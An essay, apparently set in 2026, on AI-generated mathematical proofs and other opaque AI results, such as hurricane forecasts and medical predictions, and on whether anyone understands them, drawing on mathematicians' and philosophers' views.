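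Suppose that people in 1750 had owned a machine that could settle any precisely stated question, and had asked it whether V − E + F = 2 for every solid, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. It would have printed "false" and given the picture frame as a counterexample. If they had then asked only about convex solids, it would have printed "true". Both answers are correct, but nobody could have learned from them that V − E + F measures something about holes, an idea that later became one of the foundations of topology. People discovered this by asking why the proof failed for the picture frame.

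In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem from his own work that was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist, and finding the concepts that made it easy to express.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed. It appeared in September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems used to be good measures of progress because nobody could solve one without new insights that others could then study. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts will break the link between solving problems and gaining insight, and "destroy fertile ground".

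So far, the evidence that new questions will stop arising is weak. The Jacobian counterexample led to tens of papers in a week, and AlphaEvolve's code led mathematicians to hypercubes that nobody had been looking for. But in both cases the machine's output was short enough for people to study, so neither shows what would happen after a thousand proofs that nobody reads.

### What people learn by failing

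Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He started with cubes and wrote down the differences between them:

- cubes: 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 1, 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences of those: 6, 12, 18, 24
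- differences again: 6, 6, 6

He noticed that taking repeated differences of consecutive nth powers always leads to a row of n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later learned about polynomials at school, he understood them much better because he had played with differences himself.

The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes doctoral students spending years on the details of technical arguments, until they can tell when an approach is promising. If a machine does the details for them, they could get the theorem without developing that judgement.

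Gowers's story also shows that people can learn from working on a problem that has already been solved. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than two centuries earlier, but the boy didn't know. People can still struggle with a problem after a proof has been verified, but they lose most of the professional reward for doing so. That loss comes from how mathematicians hire and promote people, which they can change.

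Some mathematicians think their field should have changed what it rewards long ago. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, argues that the community has always valued the first proof of a theorem above any better explanation of it, and that AI companies have only taken this culture to its extreme. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians also give their highest honours for illuminating second proofs. They cite Erdős and Atle Selberg's elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which came half a century after the first proof. Both sides are right to some extent, but a young researcher who needs a job can hardly plan on finding a second proof that important.

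The economist Robin Hanson suggested rewarding people who explain machine-made theorems. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Hanson withdrew the idea within hours because mathematicians agree on how to judge proofs but have few agreed ways to judge anything else.

András Juhász, who worked on the theorem about knot signatures, says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics. But he sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

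### Using a theorem at once

People can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, and some started using the Riemann hypothesis decades before anyone proved it. Gary Miller published a test for prime numbers in 1976 that is a sharper version of Fermat's. It performs a calculation with a number a, called the base, and repeats it for one base after another. A prime passes every time, and a composite number n fails for some base. But how many bases must one try before concluding that n is prime? If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, it is enough to go up to

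2 × (ln n)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number of 100 digits this is about 106,000 bases, which a computer can get through quickly.

Before November 2026, a number that passed all of them was certainly prime only if the hypothesis was true. Now any number that passes is certainly prime, and nobody had to change the program or read Alpöge's code. The practical gain is modest, because a slower test that needs no hypothesis has existed since 2002, and most people just try a few random bases and accept a tiny risk of error. But hundreds of other results that assumed the hypothesis also became unconditional on the same day.

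DeMillo and Lipton see little value in removing the condition from a conditional result. They point out that the interesting part stays valid whether or not the conjecture is true, and that nobody goes through the literature deleting the ifs. They are right about someone learning from Miller's argument, but for someone who wants to know whether a number is prime, the whole benefit of proving the conjecture is that it removes the "if".

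The example supports only some uses of such a proof, though. Miller had already worked out and understood what would follow from the hypothesis, so all he lacked was confirmation that it was true. The proof would have been much less help to someone who did not yet know what to do with it.

### Partial and late understanding

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that human understanding was never complete. Mathematicians regularly use theorems they haven't fully understood, and the classification of finite simple groups is too large for any one of them to understand. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret machine-made proofs in the same way, and thinks there will be so many that people will have to decide what is worth understanding.

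The French mathematician René Thom took the opposite position in his reply to Jaffe and Quinn. He called it unethical, in a passage Gamburd quotes, for researchers to use a result whose proof they don't understand, unless they want to disprove it. Hardly anyone could work under that rule. Gamburd's own answer to Nguyen's point is more moderate. He compares an ordinary unread proof to a promissory note, which anyone with the right training could redeem by asking to see the argument and following it. A proof that nobody can follow can't be redeemed in this way.

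That difference is real, but a proof that has only been verified can be understood later. Few people could have understood the original 17 million lines, but five days later there was a version of 76,000 lines. Understanding has often come after the proof, and Gamburd reports that the mathematician Scott Armstrong expected it to take some weeks for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding that comes late still counts, but somebody needs the time and training to reach it.

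### Will AI explain its own proofs?

M. Levent Doğan of LMU Munich, the other author published alongside Nguyen, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. Gowers considers the machines' proofs badly written but readable, and he calls the poor write-ups "almost certainly a temporary annoyance". Gamburd quotes this passage but suspends judgement on whether the write-ups will improve.

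Three mathematicians, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, posted the first paper about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction nine days after the announcement. They said they used Claude and ChatGPT most heavily to decipher what OpenAI's paper was stating. This is early evidence that AI can make a paper hard to read and also help people read it. The mathematicians did not claim to have checked that the construction was correct.

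Gamburd suggests the problem might last because companies train these systems largely on whether a checker accepts the proof, which doesn't depend on how clear the proof is. But developers could choose to reward explanations that let a reader solve a related problem. Such a reward would be harder to measure and easier to game than a checker's result, which may be why proofs improved before explanations did.

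Cohn thinks nobody can understand anything deeply by passively absorbing it, whether from a book, a video or a personal tutor. Even an excellent explanation, though it can save a reader from pointless work, leaves some work to do. If AI makes explanations plentiful, people willing to work through them will be scarce. Arpan Sadhukhan worries about this in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), fearing that brilliant results will accumulate while fewer people have the motivation or ability to understand them.

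### Theorems with no short explanation

Some results may have no explanation, or no short one. Some short theorems have only enormous proofs. Suppose we could compute, from a theorem's length, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable by checking every string of symbols up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this, so for any computable limit, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it.

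This doesn't show that any particular theorem is of this kind, and a long proof can be intelligible, as the classification of finite simple groups shows. But if the result on Pythagorean triples has only enormous proofs by cases, which Heule and colleagues think is conceivable, then no one has lost an explanation by relying on the computer proof.

Gamburd expects AI to produce proofs so tangled that no human could understand them in a lifetime. People can't tell when they have such a proof, because a shorter version may exist that no one has found. The original Riemann code might have looked impossible to understand until the short version appeared.

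### Is an unintelligible proof a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede say that a genuine proof has to be both logically correct and intelligible. On this view, OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, but it was unclear whether it had given a solution. After Alpöge's announcement, they defended the same view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a person can check the whole argument alone. A proof has to be intelligible and shareable to give people that kind of reason.

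If that argument works, their claim is about what a proof is, because something that can't justify belief is not a proof. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the one Duede made earlier with Davey about transparent checkers. If people can know a theorem a priori because a checker has accepted an opaque system's proof, then a formal proof can justify belief without being intelligible.

De Toffoli and Duede's view also makes a proof's status depend oddly on its readers. The three polynomials of the Jacobian counterexample refuted the conjecture on both 19 July and 23 July, and only people's understanding changed in between. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that "intelligible" means only that people *could* understand the argument, so the counterexample was a genuine solution from the start. But then the Riemann proof may be a genuine solution too, and nobody will know until mathematicians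 have finished trying to read it.

So their claim is better read as one about what mathematicians value, and it is strong when read that way. Weatherall and Wolfson support this separation in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that a proof can be formally correct but of little use to mathematicians, or useful but not formally correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for Navier–Stokes, says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding", and it can reasonably withhold a prize until it has both. Tao has similarly proposed that journals should not publish a result if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Rules like these decide what the community rewards, and adopting them doesn't require denying that the theorem is true.

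Gowers doubts that mathematicians agree on what they value. Some want understanding because it helps them solve problems, while for others it is the reason to solve them. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people across this range, and he did not want to tell many of them, himself included, that they had the wrong temperament.

### Signs that understanding is falling behind

A large backlog of unexplained results shows that machines are fast, but not that people have become less able to understand mathematics. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, and one could count how many of them somebody outside the company can explain after a year. But if results appear faster than people can study them, the share that people understand could fall even while they understand more mathematics than ever.

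How mathematicians reuse results would be better evidence. They can cite a theorem as a fact, as Miller's test uses the Riemann hypothesis, or take a method from its proof and apply it elsewhere. If they often cited machine-made theorems but hardly ever borrowed from their proofs, even years later, the loss that Rav feared would be real.

A more direct test would change one condition of a verified theorem, ask specialists whether the new statement is true and why, and then have an AI system settle it. Specialists who understand the theorem should do much better than chance, and their scores should rise as their understanding improves. If their scores on recent theorems stayed low year after year while those on older theorems stayed high, understanding would be falling behind.

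The hardest loss to reverse would be that of future mathematicians. According to Gamburd, Gowers mainly fears that people who would have become custodians of the mathematical tradition will no longer want to. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who now works on AI safety, has already stopped taking graduate students. One person's decision proves little, but a wider decline could be measured by counting applications to doctoral programmes. It could also happen quickly, as Thurston saw students leave the study of foliations within a couple of years.

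## Relying on opaque solutions where no proof is available

Mathematicians who can't follow a proof can still have a program check it, but people outside mathematics rarely have that option. If a computer predicts on Monday that a hurricane will reach Florida on Friday, the forecast comes with no proof to check, and by the time anyone can see whether it was right, it is too late to act. People can only look at how accurate the source's earlier forecasts were. In Duede and Davey's terms, such a source is an empirical resource, like a thermometer, and trusting it takes more than reasoning.

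### Too long to follow, or nothing to read

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that matters for accepting its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all of this. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque.

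Some processes, such as the computer proof about Pythagorean triples, are opaque only because they are too long. Humphreys suggested that such a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that examining every step could take longer than a lifetime, and that the person might still not see how the steps work together.

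A trained neural network has a different problem. It consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. In an equation for a mass bouncing on a spring, one number stands for friction and another for the frequency. The philosopher Florian Boge points out that a network's weights generally have no such meaning. A person could trace every calculation behind a small network's answer and still not know why the network gave it, so more time would not help.

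Boge also separates not knowing *how* a network learned from not knowing *what* it learned. In a 2014 test on simulated particle collisions, physicists gave a network only basic measurements, such as momentum. It did almost as well as when they added quantities they had worked out themselves, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed. The network had apparently found something equivalent in the data, but its weights didn't show what.

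### Suggestions that people test anyway

Opacity does no harm if a system only suggests what to test. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) supports this with an old distinction between coming up with ideas (discovery) and showing that they are right (justification). For example, a neural network led mathematicians to the theorem about knot signatures, but their proof doesn't use the network.

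His other example is a network that researchers trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. They measured success by how often a model ranks a place that had an aftershock above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers then found three known physical quantities, all connected with stress in the rock, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Any theory that uses these quantities has to be justified by physics and by its own predictions, so it doesn't matter that nobody understands how the network works. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had two adjustable numbers, so the network was unnecessary, although it had shown how much the old theory left out.

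Drug discovery can work in the same way. In 2020 a team at MIT trained a network to predict which molecules stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They tested the 99 molecules the network ranked highest in one collection, and 51 of them worked in the laboratory. Predictions that are wrong about half the time save a chemist a great deal of work, though a doctor couldn't prescribe drugs based on them alone. One of the molecules, halicin, later cleared infections in mice.

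Predictions of protein structure are harder to classify. Laboratories can check a predicted shape by measuring the protein, and a regular contest tests programs on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. But people want such predictions largely to avoid the measurement. Duede therefore treats protein folding as a case where the network's output is the finding. For a protein that nobody has measured, people have to rely on the program's record with other proteins and its own estimate of the prediction's accuracy.

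### Missing evidence about the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan compares equally opaque networks and argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through them is *link uncertainty*, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model with what it is supposed to be about.

One of them, Deep Patient, predicts future illnesses from medical records. It predicted schizophrenia and severe diabetes well but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. Deep Patient therefore seems to track doctors' decisions as well as disease. Another network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network's results can help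 explain why a mole needs a biopsy.

Sullivan is right that looking inside Deep Patient wouldn't supply the missing medical evidence. But opacity can make such evidence harder to get. Doctors know that a mole's appearance matters, but not whether the skin cancer network uses the relevant features. It might have learned that photographs with a ruler in them show cancer more often, because doctors measure the moles that worry them. People could test this without opening the network, by covering the rulers, but only if someone first suspected that rulers mattered.

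### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has worked n times without a failure. If it fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1 per cent, because a system that fails that often has about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 300. At that rate, 10,000 uses would produce about 100 failures. Showing in this way that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take three million clean trials.

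Trials are often less independent than they look. A hurricane model that runs every six hours makes about forty forecasts during a ten-day storm. Because these forecasts all concern the same storm and largely the same winds, they are much weaker evidence than one forecast for each of forty storms.

The bound also assumes that the system will face the same conditions in use as in the trials. Suppose all 300 trials took place in ordinary conditions, but one use in ten will take place in unusual ones. The bound of about 1 per cent then applies only to ordinary conditions. If the system always fails in unusual conditions, its overall failure rate could be almost 11 per cent. Thompson's evolved circuit had a perfect record until the temperature moved outside the range in which it had evolved. Sullivan notes that the skin-cancer network, whose training pictures showed mostly white skin, is unreliable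 on other skin tones.

### What doctors learned about aspirin

People who understand how something works can often tell which changes matter. Doctors prescribed aspirin without that understanding for more than seventy years, relying only on its past results. Bayer began selling it in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever.

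Prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, which helps explain why aspirin can make it bleed. Later research showed that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins. Blood platelets use the same enzyme in clotting and can't replace it, so the effect lasts about ten days, until the body has made new platelets. Anyone who knows this can predict that a patient who took aspirin yesterday may bleed more than usual in surgery today, which they couldn't learn from even a long record of cured headaches.

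Doctors could not foresee every danger of aspirin from Vane's account of how it relieves pain. In the early 1980s, American health officials advised against giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox because of a link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Nobody had expected this link from the mechanism, and researchers found it by comparing children who developed the syndrome with children who didn't.

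### Forecasting hurricanes in 2026

Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on records of past weather, while conventional models calculate the weather from the equations of physics. After a storm, forecasters can judge both in the same way, by measuring how far its centre was from each predicted position and averaging the distances.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports how DeepMind's forecasts compared with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's five-day predictions of storm position were up to 30 per cent more accurate, but its predictions of storm strength only matched the center's. The comparison is demanding because the center's forecasters can consult all the leading models, including DeepMind's, before they decide. Google DeepMind's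 *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes the model's benefit as up to an extra day of warning.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) recounts that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle. Conventional models at first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, but the storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. The model's average accuracy over many storms is much better evidence than one memorable success.

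These results support relying on this model for storm tracks, but a good record doesn't automatically carry over to other models, other tasks or new versions of the same model. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than averages from past storms. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. They had not yet finished testing it on ensembles, sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) makes the same point about differences between AI models.

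Average error doesn't measure everything that matters, either. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. The center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because people can't easily undo an evacuation.

Conventional models should have an advantage in weather unlike any on record, because the laws of physics they use still apply. But they also contain approximations that people adjusted to fit past weather, so they are not completely reliable in unfamiliar conditions either.

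### Accuracy or reasons in medicine

The philosopher Alex London argues that doctors shouldn't reject an accurate system because it can't explain its answers. Medicine has always used treatments that work for unknown reasons, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also done a lot of harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers had to stop a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people at high risk of lung cancer were developing it more often with the supplements than without them. London concludes that careful testing matters more than a theory of why something works, and that preferring a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will lead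 to avoidable deaths.

Those who demand reasons reply that testing can miss faults, and Creel argues that explanations help people detect them. A ​program also can't help patients if doctors won't use it, and Creel says that doctors often decline to use diagnostic programs that give no reasons, even ones shown to reduce errors.

The best-known example against relying on opaque models is a program that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. That was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide who could go home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. Researchers who could read the model noticed the problem and could correct it.

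London's supporters can reply that the program was right about what it predicted, and that the hospital should have tested it on the decision it meant to make. That is a good answer if people know what to test. A trial that sent asthma patients home would have revealed the danger, but only by seriously harming patients. Anyone who saw the rule about asthma could have stopped the trial before it began. London's argument therefore relies on trials that closely match the intended use, and it is weakest when using a system changes the conditions that made it accurate.

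Intermediate positions are possible. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the debate and finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems decide on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations produced after the answer can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Such explanations still need separate testing, because they may be wrong in the same unusual cases as the system.

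### Rules for using what nobody understands

People should test each output separately when they have the resources, as the MIT team did with its molecules. If they don't, a second method built by other people may reveal mistakes. Creel describes how cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages and found previously unknown coding errors. Agreement is weaker evidence if both methods learned from the same data.

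People who rely on an opaque system should use it only for the task and conditions it has been tested on, and write those limits down. For the skin-cancer network, this means stating which skin tones the tests covered, so that a doctor knows when to ignore its answer. Any change to the system or to the people it serves is a reason to test again.

People who rely on an opaque solution also need a fallback, and should decide in advance what would make them switch to it. For hurricane forecasting, the fallback could be to keep running conventional models and employing forecasters who can work without the AI. That costs money even in years when the AI does better, and the forecasters need regular practice or they will lose the skill.

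Finally, people should record which results nobody understands. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes verified findings from understood ones. It proposes that papers state whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and that later work disclose when it relies on one that nobody can explain. Explaining these results would count as research in its own right. Researchers would start with the results that many others depend on and those whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse. Meanwhile, people could keep using unexplained results, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works.

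## Whether there was understanding anywhere in these cases

If someone says that a machine solved a problem without understanding it, others can always reply that the understanding was somewhere else. People designed the machine, wrote the mathematics it learned from, posed the problem and built the test for an answer. If none of them understood the result, perhaps the people and machines together did. If at least one of these replies is right in every case, no breakthrough can happen without understanding somewhere. A result from May 2026 is a good test because nine mathematicians studied it closely and wrote down what they thought it had involved.

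### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair belongs to two points. Erdős got more pairs by changing the spacing. In a large grid, most points have twelve others at distance 5, four along the axes and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs. Other distances give even more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed ε above zero, no arrangement could beat n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

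On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. It was a general-purpose model, which the company was trying out on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of its proof. The grid points are the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The proof uses larger number systems, in which a number has several positions in the plane. A number containing √2, for example, has a second position, which one finds by replacing √2 with −√2. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

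1. Take a system whose numbers have f positions each, not counting mirror images. Collect the numbers with a certain denominator whose positions all lie within a fixed region, and plot one position for each.
2. Choose the system so that a fixed prime, such as 101, splits into many factors. The factors can be combined in many ways to make numbers at distance 1 from zero in every position.
3. If all of a point's positions are at least one unit inside the region's edge, adding one of these numbers gives another plotted point, one unit away.
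4. Let f grow. The share of points that lie this far inside shrinks, but the supply of numbers to add grows fast enough to outweigh the loss. There are at most A^f points and at least about B^f pairs, with B greater than A, so the number of pairs grows at least like n^(log B / log A).

With A = 100 and B = 110, the exponent would be about 1.02. In the simplified proof it exceeds 1 by only 6 × 10^(−38), but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to 1.014.

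### Designers, predecessors and posers

OpenAI's staff knew how to train the model, but that didn't explain why some number systems give so many unit distances. Knowing how to build a search system counts as understanding what it finds only if the builder can say in advance what will make a result work. Appel and Haken could do this for each configuration their program accepted, but Thompson couldn't do it for his circuit, and OpenAI couldn't do it for this proof.

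The earlier literature is a better candidate. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build endless towers of suitable number systems, and others had shown how to make primes split in them. They understood the towers, but nobody had connected them with Erdős's problem. Sawin explains why the connection was hard to see. Taking more and more points from any one number system gives a result no better than Erdős's grid. That calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size, without success. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea "very scary".

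Erdős understood the question, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, often had to work out what an ambiguous question meant. But Erdős believed the opposite of the correct answer, so he can't have understood the solution.

In an older debate about how much someone must know to pose a problem, the philosopher Michael Polanyi held that recognising a good problem already takes some unspoken sense of its solution. Herbert Simon, who helped to write the Logic Theorist, replied that a test and a way to generate candidates are enough. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* argues that a test only moves the unspoken sense into a network's learned weights, which steer the search, while the checker examines only the result. Two of the paper's four authors work for a company that sells hardware it describes. The paper's account of where the guidance lies is plausible, but guidance may fall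 well short of understanding.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought skilled results often come from processes that understand nothing, and called this "competence without comprehension". His model case was natural selection. A critic complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how. Dennett thought the critic had described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. There was a good reason for the shape of the eye's lens, for example, long before anyone existed who could state it.

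None of the arguments for hidden understanding applies to the evolution of the eye. Nobody designed the search, supplied earlier theories or posed the problem, and the test was survival. So a good solution can arise with no understanding anywhere. But evolving the eye took an immense number of organisms, and each small improvement aided survival, whereas a proof checker usually gives no credit for a proof that is nearly right.

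Dennett thought comprehension was real but came in degrees, and that it was made up of many smaller competences, none of which amounts to comprehension by itself. On that view, a machine that could explain a result, adapt it and predict what would happen under other conditions would lack nothing essential to understanding it.

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook for manipulating symbols. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that he could run any program this way and still not know what the symbols meant.

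According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Searle's critics replied that the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the man running it did not.

Searle asked whether symbols mean anything to whoever manipulates them. His argument doesn't predict what a machine will be able to do, so mathematicians can't use it to judge whether they can ask one for an explanation. The systems reply doesn't help much with the unit-distance proof either. The mathematicians who worked through the proof came to understand it, so there is no need to credit the whole system with understanding. If anything understood the proof before they did, it was the model.

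### Luck and truth-blind generation

In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the blogger vzocca accepts the proof but calls it a product of "truth-blind generation". On this view, a language model combines fragments of its training data in the same way whether it invents a false birthday or finds a theorem. The model can't tell which it has done, and people judge that afterwards. A true result is therefore lucky, even if the model's train of thought looks orderly, because such models are good at sounding orderly.

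The first step doesn't show that the correct results were accidents. Ramanujan's false formulas came from the same mind as his true ones, and the true ones weren't accidents. How often a method succeeds is what matters, and luck is very unlikely to produce a long valid proof. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a generator gets each one right nine times in ten. If the errors are independent, the whole proof will be right less than once in a billion attempts. A model that writes long valid proofs must be far more reliable than that at each step, so its output must depend in some way on which steps are valid, even if the model can't certify the result.

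vzocca concedes that one fact is awkward for this reading, which is that the model generated the proof in one go. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other attempts failed. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, also warns that the published result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI did later measure how often its models succeed on this problem, but that doesn't give their success rate on problems in general. Google DeepMind has published such a figure for one of its own systems, which solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

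Daniel Litt also spoke of luck, but he meant luck in the choice of problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he said the model was lucky to find a problem where experts had "tried and missed something". That kind of luck is compatible with a good deal of skill in solving the problem. Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but without the proof they had no particular reason to look.

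Arul Shankar gave the model more credit, concluding from an account of its reasoning that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". The model spent most of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many fields, but worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. The account includes the suggestion that the enormous complexity of some arrangements was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". But according to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI released only a "rewritten summary" of the reasoning, so this is weaker evidence than a full record would be.

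### Erdős problem 1196

A month earlier, a publicly available model had used a method that surprised specialists. A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if none of them divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers in a primitive set are large, the sum of 1/(a × ln a) over every number a in the set can't be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman had proved the best limit known at the time, about 1.399.

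Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. He told Scientific American that he hadn't known what the problem was (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model had a proof in about 80 minutes.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, turned the idea into a general method. They use a random chain of numbers that starts at 1, in which each number divides the next. They choose the probabilities so that the chain visits a large number n with probability close to 1/(n × ln n). The chain can visit at most one member of a primitive set, because no member divides another. So the probabilities for all the members add up to at most 1, and the total in the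 conjecture can't be much larger.

Going down from 12, the chain divides by 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities ln 2/ln 12, ln 3/ln 12 and ln 2/ln 12. These add up to 1 because 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

Specialists had always begun by translating the problem into probability. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that the model stayed with the original formulation, and that its proof only implied the link with probability, which people made explicit. Terence Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". In both of these Erdős problems, then, the experts' understanding had led them away from the answer.

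Arb Research got several more proofs of the theorem from GPT-5.4, and another autonomous run proved a second conjecture from 1966, so the first proof doesn't look like a single lucky output. Price couldn't verify that proof, so it is possible that no person understood it when it first appeared. Specialists understood it soon afterwards.

### Explaining, adapting and "what if"

The model was weakest at explaining. Lichtman called its raw proof "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. Yet Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes him comparing the argument to the perfect proofs Erdős imagined in God's own book. Pixton (2026), a mathematician, wrote in August that some conversations with AI models had begun, on balance, to improve his understanding of mathematics slightly.

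The evidence on adapting is better. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes giving the model a problem about the sums one can form from a set of numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had built suitable sets from powers of 4 (1, 4, 16, 64 and so on). These are useful because each is four times the one before and their sums otherwise rarely coincide, but they quickly become enormous. The model instead took much smaller numbers whose sums of a few terms never coincide, and added four times each number to the set. This kept about half of the useful relations without the enormous numbers.

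Rajagopal thought the idea completely original and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. The model found it in less than an hour. Adapting the proof this way meant keeping the property that made the powers useful and dropping the rest, which is much of what people mean by understanding a proof.

By August, Gowers had also noticed a weakness in the models. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), he suggests that they succeed by trying many ideas, while good mathematicians have a "nose" for which ones are worth pursuing. A newer version of ChatGPT would reduce his question to a narrower one five times in a row without obvious progress. He adds that an idea that seems to come from deep thought may be somebody else's idea from the training data.

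There is little evidence on "what if" questions. Sawin answered two about the unit-distance proof, explaining why its method runs into serious obstacles in three dimensions and why it is hard to use for the related problem of minimizing the number of different distances. The model's proof controlled many primes where one is enough, so the model had apparently missed that most were unnecessary. People's first proofs often have such faults too. A fairer test would be to change one condition in a model's proof and ask the model which step fails, using a problem too new for the answer to be in its training data.

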